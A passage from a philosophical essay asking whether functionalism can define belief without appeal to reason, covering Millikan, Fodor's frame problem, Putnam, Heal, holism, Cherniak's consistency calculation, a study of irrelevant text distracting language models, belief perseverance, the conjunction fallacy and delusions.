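Ruth Millikan's theory relies instead on natural selection, to which Macdonald also appealed against McDowell. The standard comes from past causes rather than from reasons. Curry explains that for Millikan belief is a biological category like "eye" or "limb". One function of beliefs is to take part in inferences that help to satisfy desires. A state's content is the condition that must hold for it to help in the way such states normally have. For example, Ada's expectation of rain normally helps her stay dry only if it rains.

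But a history of selection, like a list of dispositions, may fit more than one function. A frog snaps at flies, which are also insects and small dark objects, and snapping at any of these would have fed its ancestors. If an animal had evolved an adding mechanism but its ancestors had never met a sum above 999, addition and ⊕ would have served them equally well. Millikan answered Kripke in 1990 with the example of male hoverflies, which intercept females by turning in response to how a female's image moves across the eye. No hoverfly's ancestors met females on every possible path. Millikan argued that the mechanism's function is to follow the general rule that explains why earlier males succeeded, not one with arbitrary exceptions for cases that never arose. This is a good reason to prefer addition to ⊕, but we can't use it to decide whether the frog is after flies or insects, because neither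 description has an arbitrary exception.

Biological function also differs from reason. A rabbit that runs from every rustle wastes some energy, but one that waits for better evidence may be eaten. Natural selection can therefore favour a mechanism that produces, on very weak evidence, the belief that a fox is near. The mechanism is then working properly even though the belief is poorly supported. This suits a functionalist who wants to keep reason out of the definition of belief, but it doesn't give Brandom or McDowell the standard they were looking for.

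Making belief depend on history has another drawback. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. A copy of Ada made this way would pick up an umbrella when it saw black clouds, but on Millikan's theory it would have no beliefs at first, because its states would have no history of selection. Functionalists who define belief by present causes and effects would say that the copy expects rain. They can answer Kripke by appealing to biological function only if they give up that claim.

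### How reasons explain what people do

If reasons define the role of belief, it is harder to see how beliefs cause actions. The norm that Ada ought to take her umbrella holds even on mornings when she forgets it, so the norm alone can't explain why she takes it on other mornings.

Dennett can explain why Ada took her umbrella by the pattern her action belongs to. If she hadn't expected rain, she would have left the umbrella, whichever muscles she would have used to pick it up. This is useful causal information, even if it doesn't identify the inner event that moved her arm. Dennett expects that some version of Fodor's language of thought will turn out to describe the brain, but he treats this as a further hypothesis and thinks people could have beliefs even if it were false.

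Curry says that attitudes of belief don't contribute directly to a person's thinking, and that cognitive states of belief, if they exist, are the direct causes. Attitudes can have indirect effects, as when someone realises that she believes her job is bad and then leaves it. But if Ada takes her umbrella without thinking about her own beliefs, her attitude of belief helps us understand what she did without directly causing it. This is a serious drawback of the view, since most people think that expecting rain made her take the umbrella.

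In *The normative force of reasoning*, Wedgwood (2006) treats reasoning as a causal process in which considering the premises of an argument may cause someone to accept its conclusion. He recognises that this can happen in the wrong way, as with Davidson's climber. The thought of rain might make Ada so gloomy that she concludes the picnic is off, and she would have concluded this even if rain were perfect picnic weather. Her thoughts presumably count as reasoning only if they lead to the conclusion through a disposition to reason well.

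A functionalist can ask what the norm adds, because the disposition already explains why the thinker reached the conclusion. Wedgwood could answer that the norm identifies which disposition it is, just as a standard of correctness determines whether the machine is adding badly or calculating ⊕ well. If biological history can identify the disposition without mentioning reasons, functionalists can accept his causal explanation and leave out the norm.

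## Can the states that bear on a belief be listed?

Even if functionalists can pick out a disposition to reason without mentioning reasons, they still have to say which of a person's other states it draws on. Critics say that no finite list is enough and that only reasons supply a general rule. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that causes supply the rule.

### How a remote belief comes to matter

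Suppose Ada is organising an outdoor picnic for her firm, and a local radio forecaster predicts rain for that day. She then learns that the forecaster is the brother of Ben, who is competing with her for a promotion and would be glad to see the picnic fail. Ada may now be less sure that it will rain, even though the forecaster's relationship to Ben has no effect on the weather.

Some invented numbers show how much less. Ada starts by giving rain a probability of 0.3, and she thinks that honest forecasters predict rain before 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says that after the forecast she should raise the probability to

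(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

Once she knows about Ben, she thinks there is an even chance that his brother would predict rain whatever the charts showed. On that assumption, the brother is 95% likely to predict rain before a wet day and 55% likely to predict it before a dry one. The same calculation now gives a probability of rain of 0.285 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.43.

The belief about Ben's brother has this effect only because Ada also believes that Ben wants the promotion, that brothers help each other, and that a forecaster could get away with it. If she hears that the two men haven't spoken for ten years, their being brothers stops mattering and the probability rises back towards 0.79. Beliefs about the forecaster's relatives therefore belong on a list of mediating states for Ada today, but not for most people on most days.

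Functionalists who follow Lewis would replace the list with general principles, such as the one about beliefs of the form "if *p* then *q*". This principle predicts what Ada will conclude once she believes that if the forecaster is Ben's brother, his forecast may be worthless. But she had no such belief before today. She had to notice that two things she knew, one about a colleague's family and one about the weather, were connected, and the principle doesn't predict when people will notice such connections.

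### Fodor on how people settle what to believe

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor distinguished the systems that handle perception and language from the central systems that settle what a person believes. Perceptual systems work quickly because each uses only a restricted store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the result of the measurement doesn't reach the visual system. If the whole mind worked this way, a functionalist could list the information each part uses. Fodor thought central systems have no such restriction, and he modelled them on the way scientists test hypotheses.

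Fodor called central systems isotropic, meaning that anything a person believes may be relevant to anything else they believe. He also called them Quinean, after W. V. Quine, meaning that how well supported a belief is depends on features of the person's beliefs as a whole. Quine had argued that sentences face the test of experience together rather than one by one. In an example from Putnam, if you learn that a thief came in through a window above muddy ground, you expect footprints, but only because you assume that he walked there. If someone tells you that he was on stilts, you expect holes of a different shape.

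Step 2 of the argument against functionalism relies on isotropy. The Quinean claim raises a difficulty that would remain even if someone could complete the list. Ada can explain the forecast by supposing that rain is coming or that Ben's brother is lying, and both explanations fit what she has heard. Her choice should depend on which one leaves her with the simpler set of beliefs overall and makes her give up less of what she already thought. Simplicity is a feature of the whole set, so it can't be added to the list as one more belief.

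Fodor connected these claims with the frame problem in artificial intelligence. Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that the problem first arose for researchers who described the world to computers in formal logic, because they had to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. If a robot picks up an umbrella, the door stays the same colour and the clock keeps running, and a program that has to check every such fact will never finish. Fodor extended the problem to which beliefs a thinker should reconsider on learning something new. He described it as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view.

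An engineer might try to solve the problem with rules of thumb, such as "when you hear a forecast, consider only evidence about the weather". This rule would have misled Ada, so the machine also needs a way to determine when to apply it. If that takes another rule, the machine needs a way to determine when to apply that one too. Terence Horgan and John Tienson pointed out a related difficulty. A machine can't find what is relevant by retrieving each item from memory and checking it, because it would have to go through everything, but it seems unable to determine an item's relevance before retrieving it.

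Human beings don't search exhaustively either. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people settle for a good enough answer. Wheeler argues that the limits on their thinking don't make the frame problem go away. If these limits depend on the context, something has to recognise the context. If they apply the same way everywhere, they save effort, but there is no reason to expect that what they leave out will be irrelevant.

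Yet the frame problem is about how a mechanism could do something that people already do, if imperfectly. Unless human minds depend on something other than physical causes, some causal process in people does it, and our not knowing how that process works is no evidence that it has no causal description. Wheeler proposes a causal description in which special-purpose links between perception and action are enough within a familiar context. To move between contexts, he thinks, a system needs many parts that continuously influence one another, with no central store to search.

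Fodor's claims also concern how people come to hold beliefs, which is a different matter from what makes a state the belief it is. Ada's discovery about Ben's brother affects whether she expects rain, but it need not be part of what makes her state the belief that it will rain. Fodor accepted that anything may count as evidence for anything and still rejected holism about content, which he could do because, on his theory, content doesn't depend on inference. Functionalists who define content by inference have to say which of the connections that support or undermine a belief also help to make it the belief it is.

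### Putnam on interpretation and general intelligence

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued against the functionalism he had once proposed. He still thought that minds could be made of silicon as well as flesh, but he now denied that everyone who shares a belief, such as that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood, must have something in common that a theorist could describe in computational terms. He argued that creatures running different programs can share the belief, just as creatures with different chemistry can.

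Putnam's argument starts from how we decide that two people share a belief. When a Thai speaker says that a "meew" is on the mat, English speakers translate the word as "cat" and disregard the fact that a typical cat in Thailand may look to them like a special breed. Putnam called this "discounting differences in belief". He thought that every interpreter has to do it, because no interpretation makes another person's beliefs come out the same as one's own. But interpreters can discount only so much. If the Thai speaker went on to say that meews have gills and live in rivers, the English speakers would doubt their translation.

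Putnam argued that interpreters have to judge what is reasonable when they decide whether to disregard a difference or revise the translation. They weigh the same things that scientists weigh when evidence conflicts with a theory, such as simplicity and how much of their earlier opinion they can keep. Simplicity amounts to different things in different cases. Many translations are easy, but Putnam measured the difficulty of a task by its hardest cases. A definition that settled every case would have to describe the general intelligence that enables people to make these judgements. Putnam could use this point against Fodor's theory of content, because Fodor himself didn't expect psychologists to explain general intelligence in the foreseeable future. Putnam concluded that writing such a definition would be no easier than surveying the whole of human nature.

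Adding the environment to the definition doesn't remove the difficulty. Putnam argued that what people mean by "water" depends partly on the liquid around them and on experts in their community, so a functionalist might describe a whole society and its surroundings as one large system. But the functionalist would still have to say when members of two such systems believe the same thing, which again requires deciding which differences to disregard.

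A functionalist can reply that a definition may exist even if nobody can write it down. Putnam answered that no physically possible being could discover the right definition. He compared it to a complete formal description of human reasoning, which, by arguments like Gödel's, people could never justify using the methods it described. This is weaker than the claim he needed, because a definition can be correct without anyone being able to establish that it is. Putnam saw this objection and said the real trouble was that thinkers have too many functional descriptions rather than none. In an appendix he offered a proof that, in a certain sense, every object has every functional organisation.

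David Chalmers answered this proof in 1996. The proof matches the states of a computation only with the states that an object, such as a rock, actually passes through. A causal role also includes what would have happened with different inputs, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. If Chalmers is right, far fewer things have the organisation of a mind than the proof implies. But more than one description may still fit everything a person does and would do, as both addition and ⊕ fitted Kripke's machine.

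Putnam also objected to Lewis's version of functionalism. According to Kunitake Itō (伊藤) in *パットナムの機能主義批判* ("Putnam's Critique of Functionalism"), the objection is that Lewis's theory either amounts to behaviourism or has no content unless he says what conditions a state must meet to realise the causal role of a belief. Putnam thought that nobody had stated these conditions satisfactorily. Lewis did say that the state must have the right causes and effects, so the charge of behaviourism seems too strong. The more serious question is how closely a creature's states must fit the role.

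Ian Hacking, reviewing Putnam's book in the London Review of Books in 1989, thought it might disturb cognitive scientists less than they expected. Putnam's arguments count against his earlier hope for a single theory of the mind's place in nature. Most cognitive scientists work piecemeal and don't need a definition of believing that there are cats nearby that covers every possible believer. This is a fair defence of their research, but it doesn't help philosophers who claim that belief has such a definition. They can still distinguish defining the attitude of belief from defining its content. Putnam's examples all concern what people believe, and they give little reason to doubt that a general causal description could distinguish believing from wanting.

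### Heal on thinking along with other people

Ordinary people predict one another's conclusions all the time. Heal (2003), in *Replication and Functionalism* (first published in 1986), argued that they do this without using a theory of what bears on what, even though the practice seems to suggest that they know one. On what she calls the functional strategy, we observe people as we would stars or clouds and form hypotheses about the hidden causes inside them. On the replicative strategy, we take up the other person's starting point and think the matter through ourselves.

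Suppose Ada's friend Cleo wants to know what Ada will conclude when she learns who the forecaster is. To use the functional strategy, Cleo would need a theory for identifying which of Ada's thousands of beliefs the news would affect. To use the replicative strategy, she only has to imagine hearing the forecast herself and then learning that the forecaster's brother was her rival. Her own sense of what is relevant leads her to the answer. Heal argues that nobody has a theory of relevance, so people can't be using one to understand each other.

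Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, linked the argument to the frame problem. She argued that those who credit us with a tacit theory of other minds must suppose that the frame problem has a solution short enough to state, and that everyone learned it in early childhood. Heal allowed that people know some generalities, such as that beliefs and desires lead to action, but denied that they have a theory of what particular beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. She suspected that no human could know such a theory, but said that she had not shown this.

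Heal's paper also gives functionalists a basis for a reply. She argued that if you could disconnect your heart, feed it pretend inputs and use the results to predict how other people's hearts will behave, you would have a tacit theory of the heart on the usual understanding of tacit knowledge. This is because each feature of your heart would play the role of a sentence in the theory. The same goes for a mind used to predict other minds. She concluded that simulation should be understood as a claim about human abilities and not about mechanisms. The claim is that being able to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of being able to think about what those thoughts concern. But if Cleo's mind can stand in for a theory of relevance, some causal structure in Cleo does what the theory would do. Psychofunctionalists can hope to describe that structure, even if common sense contains no description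 of it.

Heal's argument therefore counts mainly against analytic functionalists, and even they can keep part of their view. Heal wrote that someone who accepts her view can welcome a broadly functionalist account of how belief differs from desire. For example, no state could be the belief that the picnic is ready unless it could end Ada's efforts to prepare the picnic.

In a later paper Heal used the term "co-cognition" for thinking about the same subject matter as someone else, and claimed that understanding others' thoughts requires it in the usual and central cases. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-Cognition*, replied that the claim is either false or something nobody denies. They gave a counterexample to one reading of it, that you can't predict a person's thoughts without a fair grasp of their subject. Jack knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. He hears that she believes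 Sam's "kong" has been protecting him from a hostile "bekong" that threatens his "Clear", but he can't tell whether she thinks Sam will lose his Clear. He then learns four more of her beliefs, including that kongs don't protect people in Sam's condition and that unprotected people always succumb. Jack now infers that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, although the words mean nothing to him.

Jack might still co-cognize with Pam just by sharing her grasp of "when" and "unless", so Nichols and Stich imagined a sect whose members use unknown symbols for the logical words. If Jack learns that members who accept a sentence of the form "*p* * *q*" for more than three days also come to accept "%*q*", he can predict a new belief without understanding any part of it. The remaining interpretation is that we usually rely on thinking about the same subject and could not manage without it. Nichols and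 Stich called this obviously true. They had already said that if one of them wanted to predict the other's answer to 123 + 456 + 789, he would do the sum.

The examples show that a person can predict a thinker's conclusions from the form of her beliefs alone. But Jack didn't have to find the relevant beliefs, because his informant had already picked out the four that settle the question. If Jack had received all of Pam's beliefs in no particular order, he would have faced the frame problem without any understanding of the subject to help him. Nichols and Stich were answering Heal's claim about co-cognition, and their examples don't refute her argument from relevance.

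### Choosing a defining subset

A functionalist who can't list every state that may bear on a belief could define the belief by only some of its connections. Ada's expectation of rain might have to connect with thoughts of water falling from the sky and of getting wet, while its connection with thoughts of Ben's brother would be an accident of her circumstances. Someone who has never heard of Ben could then share Ada's belief.

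The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this proposal is a problem for analytic functionalists in particular, because it revives the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. An analytic truth, such as that bachelors are unmarried, holds because of what the words mean, while a synthetic truth depends on how the world is. Connections inside the defining subset would correspond to analytic truths, but Quine argued in the 1950s that nobody can draw a principled line between analytic and synthetic truths.

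Putnam's best example comes from physics. Physicists once defined momentum as mass times velocity, *mv*, and they also held that the total momentum of colliding bodies stays the same. Einstein found that on his theory of relativity these could not both be true. He kept the principle about collisions and gave up the definition, so that momentum became

*mv* ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. For a train the difference is far too small to notice, but at 60% of the speed of light the new value is 1.25 times the old one. If the defining subset had consisted of the old definition, Einstein would have changed the subject. Putnam thought that he had discovered something about the same quantity physicists had always talked about. If even an explicit definition can give way, it is hard to be sure that any connection belongs to a belief permanently.

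Those who think that some inferences are part of a word's meaning often don't say how to identify them. *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* criticizes the philosopher Paul Boghossian for assuming a distinction between these inferences and the rest without explaining how to draw it. Michael Devitt proposed that they are the inferences that determine what a word refers to. This standard needn't mention reason if a causal theory can explain reference. But if Putnam is right, deciding whether two people refer to the same thing already involves judging which of their differences to disregard.

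Psychofunctionalists could try to find the subset by experiment. They might measure which connections survive when people change their minds about other things, and count the most durable as defining. This standard is purely causal, but prejudices can be durable too. Suppose nearly everyone in Ada's town is convinced that it always rains on public holidays, and stays convinced after every dry one. The connection between rain and holidays would enter the definition, and a visitor without the prejudice could not share the townspeople's belief that it will rain. Psychofunctionalists could accept this result, but it seems wrong. To exclude the connection, they would have to appeal to good reasons or say whose thinking counts, just as they would to exclude the feeling that rain is due after a dry spell.

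### Settling for approximate realisation

Lewis also suggested that a creature's states need only come close to fitting the whole theory. Some holists, such as Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, have accepted a similar view of meaning. They wanted to replace the idea that two people mean the same thing by a word with the idea that they mean something similar. Nobody then has to divide a belief's connections into essential and accidental ones. Ada and her brother can differ about politics and still have beliefs about the rain that are similar enough for most purposes.

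However, similarity doesn't always carry over from one pair of people to the next, as sameness does. Suppose a belief has 100 connections and two people count as sharing it if at least 90 of them match. Ada could match her brother on 92, and her brother could match their cousin on 92, while Ada and the cousin match on only 84. Ada and her brother would then share the belief, and so would her brother and the cousin, but Ada and the cousin would not. Functionalists can accept this if they treat "the same belief" as a rough expression, like "the same height". Psychologists' generalisations about people with a given belief would then also hold only roughly.

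Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a deeper objection in *Holism* (1992). To count matching connections, we must already know that the connected states match. Ada's expectation of rain and her brother's both lead to thoughts about umbrellas, but this counts as a similarity only if both thoughts are about umbrellas. If every match in content depends on other matches, we have no first match from which to establish the others. A functionalist can answer by comparing the two networks as wholes, as the Ramsey sentence does, and by tying their inputs and outputs to rain, umbrellas and other things that don't depend on anyone's thoughts.

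The comparison still needs weights. If every connection counts equally, Ada's habit of humming when she thinks of rain matters as much as her tendency to expect wet pavements. One could weight connections by their strength or frequency, which are causal measures, but these can give a silly habit more weight than an important connection that is rarely used. Few people reason from a forecaster's family to the weather, but someone who couldn't see the connection when it was explained would seem to understand forecasts less well than someone who never hummed. The obvious solution is to give more weight to connections that reflect good reasons. Stich and Levin would instead weight them by resemblance to our own thinking, which again makes the result depend on who "we" are.

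### Fragments of a mind, and 138 propositions

Both proposals treat a person's beliefs as one large network. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021), argue that to predict what people will do, we have to specify both what information they have and the purposes for which each piece is available to them. We can put this in a table that pairs each purpose with the information available for it. For example, Ada has access to the forecast when she is choosing a coat, and to the fact that the local forecaster is Ben's brother when she is gossiping with Cleo. If neither situation gives her access to both facts, she may go on trusting the forecast for weeks.

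Christopher Cherniak's work shows why no mind could avoid some division of this kind. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986) he considered the task of checking a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which has one line for every combination of truth and falsity among the propositions involved. Two propositions need four lines, three need eight, and *n* need 2ⁿ. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and let it run for 20 billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe. That is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could check

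6.3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines.

The table for 138 logically independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, so the computer would finish little more than half of them. Ada has far more than 138 beliefs.

The calculation applies only to checking every line, and other procedures can often find a contradiction, or show that there is none, without doing that. Dividing the beliefs into groups also reduces the work. If Ada's 138 propositions fell into thirteen groups of ten and one of eight, and she checked each group separately, she would need 13 × 1,024 + 256 = 13,568 lines. But she would miss any conflict between groups, and her belief about Ben's brother and her trust in the forecast might be in different groups.

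Actual minds don't keep their beliefs consistent by comparing them all. Cherniak concluded that a believer must make some of the inferences that reason recommends, but not all of them. This fits Loar's weak conditions on belief better than it fits Davidson's ideal. Cherniak's conclusion doesn't refute isotropy, since any belief may be relevant on some occasion even if nobody ever considers them all at once. It doesn't refute McDowell either, since he can say that an ideal is still an ideal when nobody can reach it.

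Of the three ways of drawing a boundary, fragmentation depends least on reason. Which beliefs are active at a given moment is a fact about memory and attention. If Ada doesn't think of Ben's brother when she hears the forecast, the functionalist records that her belief about the brother was inactive. That description requires no standard of reasoning, although calling the omission an oversight would.

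The functionalist gains a finite list for each occasion. But a definition of belief has to cover all occasions, including ones that would bring unexpected beliefs together, so it needs a full account of what makes which information available when. It must also specify how available the information has to be. Suppose Ada can recall that it will rain only when someone plays her a certain tune, and never when she is choosing a coat or planning a picnic. Most people would hesitate to say that she believes it. The natural explanation is that the information isn't available for the purposes to which it matters, and "matters" is again a word for relevance. A functionalist could instead require that the information be available in most of the situations people ordinarily face. That condition is causal, but someone could meet it and still lack the information in the few situations where it was important.

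### What language models show about relevance

Large language models, programs that learn to continue text from a vast number of examples, handle relevance without a stored list of what bears on what. In the most common design, the program calculates for each word how much weight to give the words before it. The calculation depends on the text and on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Given the story of Ada's picnic, current models can explain why the forecaster's brother matters, although no engineer programmed in a rule that family ties bear on beliefs about the weather.

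This is good evidence that a causal process can track relevance well enough to be useful in many unforeseen cases. Anyone who inferred from the frame problem that no mechanism could do so would now have to explain what these programs are doing. The claim that relevance can be *defined* by causes is a separate one, as an experiment on language models shows. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to mathematical problems and gave the problems to models trained to reason step by step. The remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, although the models still solved most of the problems.

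Both the numbers in the problem and the remark about cats affected what the models wrote, so if relevance were just causal influence, the remark would have been relevant. The researchers called it irrelevant because it makes no difference to the correct answer, which depends on mathematics and not on anything the models do. A distraction that worked on every model would still be irrelevant, so it wouldn't help a functionalist to define relevant information as whatever *typically* influences the answer. Appealing to training doesn't help either, because training strengthens whatever leads to answers marked as correct, and someone or something has to mark them.

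However, functionalists may not need to define relevance. To define belief, they might need only a description of how a system in fact selects the states that interact. In a language model, this description is finite. It consists of the program and its numerical parameters, and it covers cases that nobody listed. Step 3 is therefore false as a claim about what governs a particular system, because a general causal rule determines which states affect which.

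The same difficulty arises when we compare systems. Ada's brain and a language model select information in very different ways, and a Martian might use a third. A definition that covers all of them can't mention neurons or numerical weights, so it has to say what their selections have in common. The easiest answer is that each system mostly selects what there is reason to consider. To say this in causal terms, a functionalist would have to find a pattern in the selections themselves that includes each system's oversights and distractions, but doesn't treat every possible oversight as equally compatible with belief.

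## Do irrational beliefs show that reason is no part of the definition?

People keep believing things after learning that someone made up the evidence, and a few insist that an impostor has replaced their spouse. If reason defines belief, there should be a limit to how badly someone can think and still have beliefs. Anyone who passed that limit and still had beliefs would be a counterexample to the definition.

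Such a person would refute only one of two claims that rationalists make. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, accept that anyone with beliefs ought to hold them rationally, and they think this plausibly follows from the concept of belief. They reject the rationality constraint, the claim that a believer must in fact be at least minimally rational. Davidson, Dennett, Lewis, Loar, McDowell and Wedgwood hold some version of the constraint. Zangwill doesn't need it, because he thinks norms apply even to believers with no tendency to follow them. No discovery about how people actually think could therefore refute him.

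### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people give up an opinion of themselves when they learn that it rests on invented evidence. The participants were 60 female high school students in one experiment and 144 female undergraduates in another. Each read 25 pairs of suicide notes and tried to pick the genuine note in each pair. The experimenters had decided the scores beforehand, and told some participants that they had picked correctly 24 times and others only 10 times. They later explained that the scores were false and had been assigned at random. They then asked participants how many notes they thought they had really picked correctly, and how well they would do on a similar task. Participants given the high score still rated their own ability higher than those given the low score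 did.

In the second experiment, observers watched the task and overheard the explanation. They too kept their first impressions of the person they had watched. Some participants received a fuller explanation, in which the experimenter described how an impression can persist after people learn that it has no basis. Ross and colleagues found that this generally corrected people's false opinions of themselves.

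Later researchers found the effect with other beliefs too. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Participants tended to keep their theory even after learning that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that thinking up an explanation for the theory helped them keep believing it. In 2007 Cathy McFarland and colleagues repeated the original kind of experiment and again found that false impressions survived. But the impressions disappeared when the experimenters also told participants that the test itself was fake and measured nothing.

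These results count against any definition on which a belief must disappear when its evidence is withdrawn, but they don't show that the participants had stopped reasoning. A student who hears that she is good at spotting genuine notes may remember other occasions when she read people well, and she still has those memories after the experimenter withdraws the score. The participants also went on using their beliefs as people normally do, for instance to predict how they would perform next time. If they had drawn no conclusions from these beliefs, the psychologists would have had no evidence that the participants still held them.

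### The conjunction fallacy

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a different kind of mistake in "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols, with *T* for being a bank teller and *F* for being active in the feminist movement,

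P(*T* and *F*) = P(*T*) × P(*F* given *T*),

and multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger. If the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, and 95% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 0.0475. Yet 85% of the students chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman thought that they were judging how closely Linda resembled each description, and she sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

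Psychologists have obtained this result many times, but how often people make the mistake depends on the question. In another problem in the same paper, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. Some critics have suggested that people given the Linda problem don't make a mistake, because they take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. In 2002 Ashley Sides and colleagues tested this by asking people to bet on future events, with wording designed to rule out such readings. Many people still preferred to bet on the conjunction.

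The argument over the wording illustrates Davidson's reply to evidence of this kind. When someone says something that seems irrational, an observer can conclude either that she made a mistake or that she meant something else. Sides and colleagues could treat the answers as mistakes only because they assumed that the participants understood "and", wanted to win their bets, and would bet on what they thought likelier. In 1982 Davidson called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason", meaning that we can identify a person's mistake only if she reasons well about most things. He made charity a condition of interpreting anyone for the same reason.

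Davidson's reply explains why no experiment could show that people are irrational about everything, since the experimenters couldn't know what their participants believed. But this may only be a limit on what experimenters can find out. Smithies and colleagues compare it to competing theories about the origin of the universe, which we can understand even if we lack the evidence to decide between them. They also deny that we need to assume rationality to predict what people will do. If we know that people blush when they are embarrassed, we can predict that a man whose trousers fall down will go red, although he has no reason to. Davidson therefore still needs the assumption that an interpreter could in principle establish all the facts about belief.

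The experiments cause more trouble for anyone who says that people would reason perfectly if nothing interfered. Smithies and colleagues say they can hardly think of a current research programme in the psychology of reasoning that treats all mistakes as slips due to tiredness or lack of time. Most psychologists think that some mistakes result from the methods people normally use. Wedgwood can't explain those mistakes as interference with a disposition to reason well, unless he counts the normal methods themselves as interference.

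The weaker constraint that believers be roughly rational survives. Lewis required no more than this, and human beings meet it. Even the psychologists with the lowest opinion of human reasoning think that our rules of thumb often give sensible answers, while those with a higher opinion, such as the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, accept that people often go wrong on problems unlike the ones their ancestors faced. Lewis's definition still faces a difficulty, because its platitudes about belief are supposed to be common knowledge, and results like Tversky and Kahneman's surprised people. This suggests that we commonly overestimate how rational we are. Lewis can reply, as he did about false platitudes in general, that a state can still be a belief if it comes near enough to fitting the role.

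### Whether delusions are beliefs

A person with the Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a spouse or relative. The psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that people with the delusion recognise a familiar face but lack the emotional response it would normally produce. A man in this condition sees someone who looks exactly like his wife but feels as if he were looking at a stranger. He may then infer that she is an impostor, or she may seem to him to be one and he may simply believe it.

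Neither route makes the belief reasonable. A brain injury is a far more likely explanation of the strange feeling than an abduction. The experience also doesn't seem enough to cause the delusion, because people with damage to one part of the frontal lobes also lack the emotional response but don't think impostors have replaced their families. Many psychologists therefore add a second cause, such as a failure to evaluate new beliefs properly.

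Patients with this delusion act differently from one another. Some become upset or attack the supposed impostor, and some offer evidence for what they say. Others show no concern about what happened to the missing spouse and live contentedly with the replacement. Those who call delusions beliefs point to the first group, and to cases in which patients reason from a delusion. For example, a man with the Cotard delusion, who thought he was dead, visited South Africa and concluded from the heat that he was in hell.

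Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that delusions are too unresponsive to reason to be beliefs, and that patients mistake their imaginings for beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks some patients fit the stereotype of believing so incompletely that there is no fact about whether they believe what they say. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010), argues that delusions are beliefs and that we should give up the rationality constraint instead. She points out that prejudice, superstition and self-deception are irrational in the same ways, though usually less so, and nobody denies that they involve beliefs.

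Smithies and colleagues agree with Bortolotti that delusions are beliefs, but they think her argument can't refute the view that belief requires minimal rationality. She counts delusions as beliefs partly because they respond to evidence, connect with other beliefs and affect behaviour. These connections must be at least slightly sensible, since otherwise any causal connection would qualify. If she is right that delusions have them, delusions meet a minimal standard of rationality. A standard too high for delusions to meet would also rule out many everyday beliefs, so delusions would add nothing to the case against it.

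The rationality constraint has so far survived partly because its defenders haven't said exactly how much rationality it requires. When they are shown an irrational state, they can lower the standard or deny that the state is a belief. Lewis said that believers must be rational enough for common-sense psychology to predict and explain what they do. This makes the constraint more definite, but it also makes the contented Capgras patient a hard case, because common sense can predict what he will say about his wife but not how he will treat her.

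### Lewis's madman and a community of the mad

Lewis invented the most extreme example himself. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he imagined a man whose pain feels like ours but has different causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. Lewis thought that such a man was possible, which is a difficulty for his own definition of pain by its causal role.

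Lewis's solution was to look at the role a state typically plays in a population. Suppose a certain neural state plays the role of pain in nearly all human beings. The madman is in pain because he is human and is in that state, although it doesn't play that role in him. Lewis later said the same about belief. Suppose another neural state plays the role of expecting rain in other people, but in one man it is caused by clear skies and leads him to water the garden. On this version of Lewis's theory, he expects rain, even though that expectation makes little sense given what he sees and does.

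With this change, the rationality constraint requires only that the members of a population be roughly rational for the most part. Smithies and colleagues argue in three steps that it still excludes some possible believers.

1. Start with a patient who has the Capgras delusion, and remove every sensible connection between the delusion and his evidence, reasoning, speech and behaviour. He still feels utterly convinced, whenever he considers the matter, that an impostor has replaced his wife. So he still believes it.
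2. Extend this from one belief to all his beliefs. He still feels convinced of many things, so he still has beliefs.
3. Extend it to everyone of his kind. If he has beliefs when he is the only madman, he has them when all the others are mad too.

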